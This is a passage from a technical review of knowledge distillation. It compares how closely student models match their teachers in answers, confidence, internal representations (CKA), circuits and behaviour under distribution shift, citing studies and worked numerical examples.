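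To measure fidelity, they counted how often the student's and teacher's final answers matched, and compared the reasoning each wrote before answering. Distilled students wrote reasoning more like their teachers' than fine-tuned students did. But the students that most resembled their teachers did not perform best. The table gives Spearman rank correlations with student performance. A correlation of 1 means that the two measures rank the students identically, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

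| Mathematics set | Agreement on answers | Similarity of written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| AddSub | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| MultiArith | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| SVAMP | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| SingleEq | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Most of these correlations are too weak to distinguish from zero. The clearest exception is the negative correlation for agreement on MultiArith. On the commonsense questions, the correlations with agreement ran from −0.32 to 0.21. All the correlations are across different students, and both agreement and the benefit of distillation varied with student size, so they don't show what would happen if a given student copied its teacher more closely.

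The measure of reasoning needs more caution because it compares wording. Ramesh and colleagues used BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share. Suppose a teacher writes "There are 3 boxes with 4 pens each, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 pens." A student that writes "Adding 4 for every box gives 4 + 4 + 4 = 12" has reasoned equivalently but would score low because it shares few word sequences with the teacher. A student that writes "There are 3 boxes with 4 pens each, so there are 3 + 4 = 7 pens" would score high despite its wrong answer.

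As a check, the researchers also compared the texts using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning. The two measures had a correlation of 0.97, so the result is not due to a quirk of BLEU's word matching. Both measures could still miss a change to a single symbol that alters the method. Near-identical explanations are good evidence that the student reproduces the teacher's wording, but different wording is weak evidence of different reasoning. Neither measure shows whether the written steps produced the answer.

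The teacher's signal did affect how well these students performed. Adding strong random noise to the teacher's logits cut one student's mathematics score from 55.9 to 5.9 per cent. This does not refute the results with uniform targets, because strong noise pushes the student towards particular wrong tokens and a uniform target does not.

### When data are scarce

The best evidence that closer copying helps comes from students with little data of their own. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained teachers on a full set of images and gave students of the same architecture only a fraction of it. They compared distillation with training on the labels and with label smoothing, the ingredient that explains the success of uniform targets. On CIFAR-100 they found:

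| Share of the images | Accuracy, labels only | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 0.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 10% | 35.4% | 0.4 points | 25.5 points |
| 20% | 53.2% | 0.5 points | 16.7 points |
| 40% | 65.7% | 0.6 points | 8.8 points |
| 100% | 74.4% | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |

Label smoothing also softens the targets, but it gives a gain of less than one point, so softer targets can't account for a gain of 25. The teacher was trained on ten times as many images as the student, and its probabilities carried some of what it had learned from them. When the researchers kept only the teacher's top answer, the gains shrank.

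Students that gained more agreement over the control also tended to gain more accuracy, but part of that correlation arises because a gap in accuracy limits how often two models can agree. With a tenth of the images, the label-trained student was 39 points less accurate than a model trained on all of them, so it could agree with a teacher of that accuracy on at most 61 per cent of test images. The distilled student was only about 14 points behind and could agree on up to about 86 per cent. A student that approaches the accuracy of a much better teacher will almost always agree with it more, however it learned.

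### Why the findings differ

A simple model of copying reconciles most of these results. Suppose, as in the invented example, that distillation makes a student adopt its teacher's answer on a random share f of the items where they would otherwise have differed. The student gains f · p₁₀ where only the teacher was right and loses f · p₀₁ where only the student was right. Since p₁₀ − p₀₁ equals a − b,

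change in accuracy = f · (a − b)

where a is the teacher's accuracy and b is the student's accuracy without the teacher. Closer copying raises accuracy if the teacher is better than the student would be alone, and lowers it if the teacher is worse. If they are equally good, copying changes which items the student gets right but not how many.

With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the teacher is about 39 points better, so an f of 0.65 would produce the 25-point gain. In self-distillation on the full data, a and b are equal and the model predicts no gain. This is close to what Mason-Williams and colleagues found, since the improvements were small and came mostly from softer targets. On a large set of food photographs, Lanzillotta and colleagues used a teacher that was 70.8 per cent accurate. A student trained on labels reached 81.8 per cent, and distillation lowered that to 75.1.

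The model fails to explain the results on the car photographs, where the teacher was also less accurate than a label-trained student, at 55.0 against 70.2 per cent, yet the distilled student reached 73.8. With only about 40 training images for each kind of car, the similarities between classes in the teacher's probabilities may have helped the student more than the teacher's top answers did. The model also doesn't explain why distillation gained 2.1 points on the full CIFAR-100 dataset when smoothing gained 0.5. Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned the temperature for each dataset, which can bring out differences between the wrong classes that are invisible at temperature 1.

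Ramesh and colleagues' weak correlations are compatible with the data-size results because the two studies measured agreement with the teacher differently. Lanzillotta and colleagues subtracted the agreement of a control student that had seen the same data. Ramesh and colleagues correlated raw agreement across students of different sizes, so much of what they measured was agreement that any competent student would show.

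Accuracy may also improve without a change in agreement. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) covers four teacher-student pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10, an easier set of photographs in ten classes. Accuracy improved significantly only for the larger students, and only when they learned from the teacher's intermediate activations. But agreement with the teacher was about the same in every pair.

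### What happens to the teacher's uncertainty

The dispute so far has been about answers, but a student can keep its teacher's answers and change its confidence in them. Users who act on that confidence therefore have more to lose from poor copying. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distinguish the uncertainty within one student from the variation between students distilled separately from the same teacher. Ideally, each student would be as uncertain as its teacher, and all the students would be alike.

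Language-model distillation often uses a single sampled reply to each prompt, which can turn the first kind of uncertainty into the second. Suppose a teacher gives answer A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, and ten students each learn from one sampled reply. About six will then give A with probability 1, and about four will give B with probability 1. Their average reproduces the teacher's probabilities, but no single student does. Cui and Pei prove that the students' average entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) can't exceed the teacher's if the students' averaged distribution is no more spread out than the teacher's. They tested that condition with GPT-2, an early language model, as the teacher, using the variety of the sampled replies as a stand-in for entropy. It held for at least 99.96 per cent of prompts.

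One remedy is to train the student on several teacher replies to each prompt. Cui and Pei measured how well the variety of a student's replies tracked the variety of its teacher's from prompt to prompt. The share of variation explained (R²) was 0.071 with one reply and up to 0.152 with five. But it was 0.151 for a student fine-tuned on correct answers without a teacher. The extra replies therefore offset the harm from single-reply distillation, but the student still tracked its teacher no better than one trained without a teacher.

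Cui and Pei report that small classifiers keep their teacher's uncertainty, but some of their own results are evidence against this. They trained students only on the teacher's top answers and compared average entropy on the test set. On a forest-cover dataset, a logistic regression teacher was 71.75 per cent accurate and its student 71.69, yet average entropy fell from 0.80 for the teacher to 0.41 for the student. On the items each model got wrong, it fell from 0.88 to 0.49. Cui and Pei call such differences insignificant because the ranges of entropy across individual items overlap. But the overlap reflects how much the items vary, not how precisely the averages are known, and with 10,000 items a drop of nearly half is far too large to be chance. On several smaller datasets, the student's average entropy did stay close to the teacher's.

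This is a case of equal accuracy but different behaviour. If a pipeline accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a human, such a student will probably send fewer answers for review, and more of its errors will get through.

Copying the teacher's confidence more closely may not improve a student, because the teacher may itself be overconfident. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher's average confidence on algebra problems was 74.5 per cent, but it was right on only 44.7 per cent of them. A student trained on its probabilities had an average confidence of 48 per cent and an accuracy of 26.6 per cent. The researchers then trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the teacher's internal activations and used the probe as the teacher instead. The new student had an average confidence of 35.5 per cent and an accuracy of 29.4 per cent, so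 it was both more accurate and less overconfident than the student trained on the original teacher's outputs.

The same applies to confidence that a model states in words. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes experiments that trained copies of Qwen3-14B on different confidence labels. On one group of hard questions, the original model was right 14 per cent of the time but stated an average confidence of 68 per cent. A copy trained on those statements stated 76 per cent, and a copy trained on a probe's estimates stated 30 per cent.

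A weaker student can become overconfident by copying a well-calibrated teacher's confidence. If the teacher is right on 90 per cent of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, and the student copies that confidence exactly but is right on only 80 per cent of them, the student's confidence is too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. The student's small mistakes accumulate and lead it into situations that the teacher would not have reached, where the teacher's calibration may no longer apply. Researchers have hardly tested whether calibration survives distillation in agents.

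An extreme case is a teacher that has information the student will never have. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examined training in which one model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees extra material such as a worked solution. On science questions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0 to 49.1 per cent and its average stated confidence from 89.7 to 97.2 per cent. The gap between the two narrowed only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. When the researchers replaced the teacher's confidence with the student's own measured success rate, average confidence fell to 38.2 per cent, which was somewhat too low.

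A developer who replaces a teacher with its student should therefore compare the student's confidence with the student's accuracy, and use the results to recalculate any threshold for human review.

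## Comparisons of internal representations and circuits

A student can match its teacher's answers and confidence but compute the answers differently. Researchers look inside both networks partly because they hope to predict how the student will behave on untested inputs. Some compare activations, the numbers that neurons produce as a network processes an input. Others look for the components that carry out a particular computation and remove them to see what changes.

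### Centred kernel alignment

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron rarely works, because their layers may differ in width and the fifth neuron of one need not correspond to the fifth neuron of the other. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) instead run the same inputs through both networks and compare which inputs produce similar activations in each. If a car and a truck produce similar activations in the teacher and a carrot produces very different ones, a student with similar representations should show the same pattern.

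Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), usually takes this linear form:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X has a row for each input and a column for each teacher neuron, and Y is the same for the student. Each column has its average subtracted, so it sums to zero. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a teacher layer has two neurons and a student layer has one:

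| Image | Teacher neuron 1 | Teacher neuron 2 | Student neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Carrot | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Potato | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The student's neuron matches teacher neuron 1 and is uncorrelated with neuron 2, so YᵀX is (4, 0) and the numerator is 16. ‖XᵀX‖ is √32, or about 5.66, and ‖YᵀY‖ is 4, so the CKA is 16 / (5.66 × 4), or about 0.71. The student layer still separates vehicles from vegetables but no longer separates cars from trucks.

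Renumbering the neurons, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose a measure sensitive to such stretching because one that ignores it can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are test inputs. In their experiments, CKA matched corresponding layers of networks with different starting weights and widths, where older measures failed.

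A drawback of this choice is that CKA rises to 0.99 if teacher neuron 1 takes the values 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, even though the student layer still gives a car and a truck the same activation.

### High similarity without matching behaviour

Stanton and colleagues measured CKA in the experiment where some students started from their teacher's initial weights. They reported it for three successive blocks of layers.

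| Student's starting weights | CKA, early | CKA, middle | CKA, late | Agreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 77.2% |
| Teacher's initial weights | 0.951 | 0.937 | 0.890 | 77.1% |

The shared start raised CKA by at most 0.012, which is less than the standard deviation between trials and could be due to chance. A stronger reason for caution is that networks whose layers had a CKA of about 0.9 still gave different answers on 23 per cent of the test images.

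Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed that CKA can be insensitive to changes that reduce accuracy. They deleted directions from the activations of BERT's last layer, starting with those in which the activations varied least. The CKA difference between the original and reduced activations did not exceed the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds until 97 per cent of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the remaining activations to label sentences as positive or negative had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

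An older measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation, crossed its threshold after 55 per cent of the directions had been removed, when accuracy was still 75 per cent. But it was too sensitive to the random seed, and changing the seed affected it more than moving to a quite different layer of the same network. Ding and colleagues got more consistent results from the orthogonal Procrustes distance, the distance left between two sets of activations after rotating one as close as possible to the other.

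CKA can also be low when little of importance has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that if there are thousands of inputs, moving the activations for just one of them far enough can bring the CKA between two otherwise identical layers close to zero. They then retrained an image network to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs. They made all the layers look alike, made them all look unlike, and even arranged the grid of scores into the shape of a Christmas tree. Accuracy started at 85.9 per cent and stayed above 85 per cent throughout.

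Davari and colleagues checked the altered networks by accuracy, so these networks may have answered some images differently from the original. They note that many of these distortions may not arise in ordinary training, and they advise using CKA alongside other measures rather than rejecting it. Their comparison of an untrained network with a trained one is more directly relevant to students, because the early layers of the two networks had a high CKA. A high CKA between student and teacher therefore needs a control, just as high agreement does.

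### Similar outputs from different representations

Similar outputs don't guarantee similar internal representations either. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer before the output, where a network computes each class's logit as the dot product of the input's activations and that class's weights. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their last-layer activations must be the same up to an invertible linear transformation, provided the activations and weights are varied enough. But they proved that a very small KL divergence between the networks' output distributions does not guarantee that the activations are even approximately related in this way.

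A small KL divergence between student and teacher doesn't guarantee similar activations, because KL divergence gives almost no weight to improbable classes. Suppose a teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.9999, 0.00009 and 0.00001, and a student swaps the last two. The divergence is only 0.0002, but the logits of both unlikely classes have moved by 2.2, and those logits depend on where the input lies relative to the classes in the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues use the same effect in their proof, with networks that become ever more confident while their activations stay different. They also found clearly dissimilar activations in real networks that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10.

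*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that closely matching logits guarantee similar last-layer activations, while closely matching probabilities do not. In its distillation experiments, students that matched logits kept more of the teacher's representation than students trained on KL divergence. Distillation at a very high temperature amounts to matching logits, so it may have the same advantage. The proof does not cover earlier layers, so two networks could still reach the same last-layer activations through quite different computations.

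### Finding a circuit by removing its parts

Activations show what information a layer contains but not whether the network uses it. Circuit analysis tests this directly. Each layer of a language model such as GPT-2 has several attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. A circuit is a small set of heads and MLPs that together carry out a task.

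Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its 6-layer distilled student, DistilGPT-2. In their main task, a text mentions four rising numbers among unrelated words, and the model must supply the next number. They measured performance as the logit of the correct number minus the logit of the last number in the text. The teacher scored 6.11 and the student 3.75, so even the student made the correct number about 43 times as probable as the last number in the text.

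To test each component, they ablated it, which means they replaced its output with its average output on scrambled prompts. They counted a component as part of a model's circuit if ablating it lowered the score by at least 20 per cent. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, both models kept about 80 per cent of their score. When they ablated only the circuit, both scores fell slightly below zero, so the circuits account for most of the performance on these prompts.

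Haskins and Adams then matched heads by what they do. The table adds the same losses in logits, calculated from each model's own score.

| Role of the head | Loss, teacher | Loss, student | Teacher, in logits | Student, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the numbers | 33% | 88% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Carry them to the last position | 42% | 73% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Work out the next number | 35% | 78% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

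The student had no counterpart to a fourth teacher head, which links items to earlier ones, although ablating that head reduced the teacher's performance by 28 per cent. One student MLP appeared to combine the work of two teacher MLPs. The student also lacked a teacher MLP that pushed the answer towards the last number in the text, and this absence was a small improvement.

The percentages exaggerate how much more the student depends on single heads, because its score was lower to begin with. In logits, the heads that carry the numbers to the last position matter about equally in both models. The mean loss over all components was 3.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 12.2 per cent in DistilGPT-2, but part of this difference comes from the student having half as many layers. Halving the number of layers would double the mean even if the remaining components shared the same work in the same proportions.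 The observed ratio is about four, so the work is probably still somewhat more concentrated in DistilGPT-2.

Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B are the most useful pair for the question of equal accuracy. Minitron 4B is a student made by deleting half of the teacher's layers and then distilling. It scored slightly higher than its teacher on the number task, yet it had eight components whose individual ablation reduced performance by at least 20 per cent, compared with two in the teacher. The student's average performance drop was 2.6 times the teacher's, not far above the doubling expected from having half as many layers.

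Similar activations are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. For example, the activations of an MLP in BERT and one in its distilled student, DistilBERT, had a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical in direction. Yet ablating each model's MLP reduced the teacher's score by 77 per cent and the student's by 5 per cent.

Haskins and Adams also propose a single alignment score, which multiplies the similarity of each matched pair of components by how nearly equal their importance is, then averages over all pairs. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.918 on a task that the student can't do at all. A likely reason is that most components have little importance in either model, and this near-equal importance raises the score. The scores are therefore hard to interpret without a comparison between unrelated models. For example, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which was not distilled from GPT-2, still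 scored 0.765.

### Which circuits survive halving the depth

DistilGPT-2 failed at indirect object identification. Given "When Ann and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Ann". In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared this task with a greater-than task, in which the model completes a sentence saying that something lasted from, for example, 1732 to 17-something, and should choose an ending above 32.

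| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Greater-than, accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Greater-than, probability on valid years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

On the indirect object task, the student did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two names, so it was biased towards the wrong one. In GPT-2, heads called name movers copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no student head that did so. Haskins and Adams, who studied the same two models, found a head with a similar pattern in the student's last layer, but it gave much less attention to the right name. The mechanism has clearly stopped working in the student, though a weak trace of it may remain.

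On the greater-than task, the most important student head was head 1 in layer 4, counting layers from zero. Its attention pattern had an average correlation of 0.945 with that of head 1 in the teacher's layer 9, which compares the years. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this active remapping. Inheritance is a simpler explanation, because DistilGPT-2's layers started as copies of every other GPT-2 layer. All three pairs of heads in the number task, including this one, have the same head number in teacher and student. The student probably kept these heads from its starting weights, which a student with a new architecture could not do.

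Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the student's fewer layers. Position in the teacher can't be the whole explanation, because similar shares of the two circuits' heads lie in the teacher's upper six layers: 19 of 26 for the indirect object circuit and four of six for the greater-than circuit. The indirect object circuit does have more successive steps, but two circuits in one pair of models are too few to test the idea. The researchers also didn't verify the whole chain of steps in the student's greater-than circuit.

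There was little sign of the failure in the CKA scores. On ordinary children's stories, CKA averaged 0.92 between layers at the same relative depth, falling to 0.79 in the late layers. The student's accuracy on the task was enough to reveal the problem without looking at its internals. DistilGPT-2 is also worse at predicting text in general, with a perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between) 52 per cent higher than GPT-2's on those stories. The result shows that an average over many texts can hide the loss of one skill, but because the student was less accurate than its teacher, it doesn't show that equally accurate models use different circuits for a task.

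### Training a student to match the teacher's components

If ordinary distillation doesn't control which mechanism the student learns, developers could train for the mechanism directly. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) did this in *Circuit Distillation*, using a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights as the teacher and models with 1 and 3 billion as students. They chose two tasks whose circuits earlier research had described. In entity tracking, the model reads which object is in which box, then names the contents of one box. In the theory-of-mind task, it says where a character believes an object is after someone else has moved it.

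The method first ablates each circuit head in both models and pairs each student head with the teacher head whose removal has the most similar effect on accuracy. Training then minimises

L = L_task + λ · Σ (1 − CKA)

L_task measures the error on the teacher's answers, the sum runs over the paired heads, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Only the student's circuit heads change, which make up about 11 to 15 per cent of its attention heads. The teacher's accuracy was 85 per cent on entity tracking and 76 per cent on theory of mind.

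| Training | Tracking, 1B | Tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 72% | 55% | 58% |
| All weights, teacher's probabilities | 76% | 78% | 61% | 63% |
| Circuit heads, teacher's answers | 73% | 77% | 59% | 62% |
| The same, plus CKA with whole layers | 74% | 79% | 59% | 63% |
| The same, plus CKA with paired heads | 77% | 82% | 64% | 65% |
| The same, plus CKA with random heads | 58% | 63% | 49% | 49% |

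Matching paired heads added 3 to 5 points over training the same heads on answers alone, and 1 to 4 points over standard distillation of the whole model. The significance tests covered only the comparisons with students trained on answers, so the 1-point gain over standard distillation in particular may be noise. The drop with random heads shows that the choice of partner matters, but it doesn't prove that the chosen partners do the same job, because two heads can be equally important for different reasons.

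Wadhwa and colleagues therefore checked whether the 1-billion-weight student had acquired the teacher's mechanism for entity tracking. The CKA between paired student and teacher heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, but training had maximised this measure, so two other changes are better evidence. Three student heads correspond to teacher heads that fetch the right object. The share of their attention on that object rose from 37 to 56 per cent, compared with 44 per cent after training on answers alone. The rank correlation between the causal importance of student heads and that of their teacher partners rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone.

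The student's heads thus came to work more like the teacher's. But the main results are accuracies, which don't show whether the student also gave the teacher's answers more often, including its wrong ones. The method also needs a known circuit, access to the teacher's weights and a student that can already do the task a little, so it is unsuitable for copying a model's behaviour in general.

### When a different mechanism predicts different behaviour

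Some internal differences can't affect behaviour. If an engineer renumbers the neurons in a layer and reorders the next layer's weights to match, the network gives the same output for every input. Other differences don't affect outputs on the test data but would affect them on other inputs. Suppose two networks report whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of 1s. One switches between "even" and "odd" at each 1, and the other counts the 1s but can't count past twenty. They agree on every sequence with up to twenty 1s, but we can predict from the counting network's mechanism that it will fail on sequences with more. If it could count without limit, the two networks would compute the same function in different ways.

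Real networks trained on this task differ internally even without compression. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) covers 30 small networks that all reached 100 per cent accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Those sizes depend on where the researchers set the threshold for "carrying" the answer. Even so, comparing separately trained networks shows how much circuits vary without compression, and the studies of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 would be stronger with such a control.

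A circuit also doesn't identify a unique algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the relation between circuits and algorithms as many-to-many, so different circuits can also implement the same algorithm. Labels such as "name mover" are hypotheses about what an attention head does, and researchers usually test them on a narrow set of prompts.

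Ding and colleagues tested more directly whether internal differences predict differences in behaviour. They compared networks that differed in their random seeds, checking whether differences in activations on ordinary data predicted differences in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Sometimes they did, but on one set of models none of the similarity measures did better than chance. Activations on ordinary inputs may not reflect the behaviour that matters, such as a backdoor that only particular inputs trigger. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) proposes comparing the weights directly, without test inputs, but the method requires networks with special activation functions.

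The most informative experiment combines internal and behavioural evidence. Researchers first ablate components, or transplant activations from one run of a model into another, to establish which components produce an answer. They then find inputs on which the mechanisms proposed for the teacher and student should give different answers, and run both models on them. This can reveal, for instance, that the student relies on a misleading cue. If the models still agree on a wide range of such inputs, the internal difference is probably just a different way of computing the same answers.

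DistilGPT-2's failure on indirect objects would be a good test case for this. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that the student favours whichever name appears more often, which in these sentences is always the wrong one. If so, mentioning Ann twice more before the final clause should make the student correctly answer "Ann", and doing the same for Ben should make its errors more frequent. The teacher's answers should hardly change in either case.

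## Behaviour on inputs that the benchmark does not contain

A benchmark usually contains the same kinds of input as the training data, so a model can score well by relying on cues that fail on other inputs. If nearly all the cow photographs in the training data and the benchmark show grass, a network that recognises grass will pass the test but fail on a cow on a beach. A student that relies on grass and a teacher that relies on the cow's shape would agree on nearly every test image. The difference appears only under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ in kind from the training data.

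### Pruning and unusual images

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for losses of this kind in pruned image networks. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several levels of pruning, gradually removing the smallest weights during training, and compared them with 30 unpruned networks. They also rounded the weights of some networks after training. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy on that class had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images, out of 50,000, on which the compressed networks' most common answer differed from that of the original networks.

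| Compression | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% of weights removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

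Removing half the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points but significantly affected 170 classes. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger than the gains. The evidence that the mildest compression affects particular classes is much weaker. A test at the 5 per cent level would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the counts of 58 and 68 are only slightly higher than expected. Rounding to 16 bits should rarely change a network's answer, yet the most common answer changed on 2,019 images. Many of these are probably near-ties, on which any two groups of 30 networks might differ in their most common answer.

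Even the unpruned network classified only 39.8 per cent of a sample of the affected images correctly, compared with 76.8 per cent of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people describe 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. The official label was wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of the affected images and 9 per cent of the others. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects, or to require a distinction between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab. Some of the predictions that pruning changed were therefore for images with no clear right answer.

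Pruning also reduced accuracy more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones. Removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 5 per cent of its original value. The reduction was 40 per cent on images with added shot noise, a kind of random grain, and 8 per cent on images with altered brightness.

Later researchers confirmed that pruning damages accuracy unevenly but disagreed about when. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022), a pruned network trained on photographs of faces kept its accuracy on the ethnic group that made up 42 per cent of the data but became much less accurate on a group that made up 7 per cent. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, found that heavy pruning does the most relative damage to classes the network already recognised poorly,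 but that light pruning can narrow the differences between classes. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) reports that the training images pruning affected most, for better or worse, were atypical and sometimes mislabelled.

*A Winning Hand* (2021) contradicts the finding about altered photographs, since some of its pruned networks were more robust to corrupted images than the originals. This seems to depend mainly on having a large enough original network and using "lottery ticket-style" pruning, which searches for a sparse subnetwork that trains well from early weights. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) covers small networks that detect intrusions from tables of data. Most of the uneven damage in those networks came from pruning every layer separately, including the small first layer, and was avoidable. Pruning can therefore cause uneven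 damage, but how much depends heavily on the method.

### How students come to rely on misleading cues

In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024) define the mechanisms a student should copy in terms of how a model responds to counterfactual inputs, which are copies of an input with one feature changed. A model uses shape as its mechanism if its answer stays the same whenever the background changes but the object's shape does not. Two models are mechanistically similar if their answers stay the same under the same changes. The definition covers only behaviour, so two models with different internal circuits can still share a mechanism.

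To control the features, the researchers joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of a garment whose class had the same number. They also scrambled a box of pixels in the photograph, and the position of the box indicated the class. The photograph, the garment and the box position were each enough to identify the class. The researchers trained ResNet-18 teachers and students on 49 combinations of datasets, where each dataset contained one or more of the features. They then tested the models on images with some features removed.

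When both datasets contained the box, students used it with nearly 100 per cent accuracy and learned little from the photographs. The teachers had the same bias. But a student could also learn a cue that its teacher did not use. If the teacher relied on the box, and the distillation images contained both boxes and matching garments, the student could learn to predict the teacher's answers from the garments instead. The two would then agree on the distillation images but disagree on images without the box.

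Neural networks tend to learn the simplest useful feature. Once a simple cue predicts the teacher's outputs, the student has little remaining error from which to learn a harder one. A second experiment, on sequences of bits, varied how often a simple cue gave the right answer. The teacher had learned only the harder rule. Students also learned that rule unless the cue was right in every distillation example, but they needed more training steps when the cue was right more often.

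Wu and colleagues then tried two ways of copying the teacher more fully. Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the distillation loss for differences in slope:

penalty = ‖J_S(x) − J_T(x)‖²

J_S and J_T contain the slopes of the student's and teacher's outputs with respect to each input value. If the student and teacher give the same score but have slopes of 4 and 1, a loss that compares only scores is zero, while this penalty is (4 − 1)² = 9. The method therefore uses information about nearby inputs that ordinary distillation does not use.

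The penalty had small benefits. Students copied somewhat more of the features found only in the teacher's data and picked up fewer of those found only in their own. KL divergence from the teacher fell when the teacher's and students' datasets contained the same features but rose when they did not. On the bit sequences, the penalty helped students learn the harder rule faster.

Contrastive training makes the student's activations for an image, in the layer before the output, easy to match with the teacher's activations for the same image and hard to match with those for other images. This gave the lowest KL divergence of the three methods and strongly suppressed the box cue when only one of the two datasets contained it, but it reduced accuracy by around 40 per cent. The low divergence is not clear evidence of better copying, since uniform targets also lowered it in the ImageNet comparison.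 Wu and colleagues suggest that longer training might restore the accuracy, but they did not test this. They also caution against generalising from these datasets.

### Invariances that students acquire without seeing them

A student can also resemble its teacher in ways that clean accuracy does not show. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They trained the ResNet-18 students without these alterations. The teacher classified a photograph and a recoloured copy the same way 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.1 per cent for a distilled student and 71.3 per cent for a student trained on labels.

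Distillation closed about half the gap in colour invariance, although the two students' accuracies on ordinary photographs were only about a point apart (70.0 and 71.1 per cent). The benefit was much smaller when the teacher had not trained on altered colours, and artificially softened labels gave only a marginal improvement. Most of the invariance must therefore have come from this particular teacher.

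Ojha and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how this is possible. Suppose a teacher's score for an image is twice the image's shape value and does not depend on colour. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other.

| Image | Shape | Colour | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

A student trained on the labels could classify all three images correctly using colour alone. A linear student that must reproduce the scores has only one solution, which gives colour a weight of zero, because images 1 and 3 have different colours but the same score. It learns to ignore colour without seeing a recoloured image.

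This works only if the data separate the two features. If image 3 had a shape value of 0.5 as well, the teacher's score would be 1, and a student could match all three scores using shape, colour or any mixture whose weights add up to 2. The bit sequences on which students failed were similar, since the cue worked in every example. Deep networks are also more flexible than linear ones, so the teacher's scores constrain them less.

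A test on familiar images can miss the transfer almost completely. In another experiment, the teacher trained on four collections of photographs and the students on only three of those.

| Test collection | Student trained on labels | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 (new to the students) | 54.3% | 71.8% |
| LabelMe | 61.1% | 60.7% |
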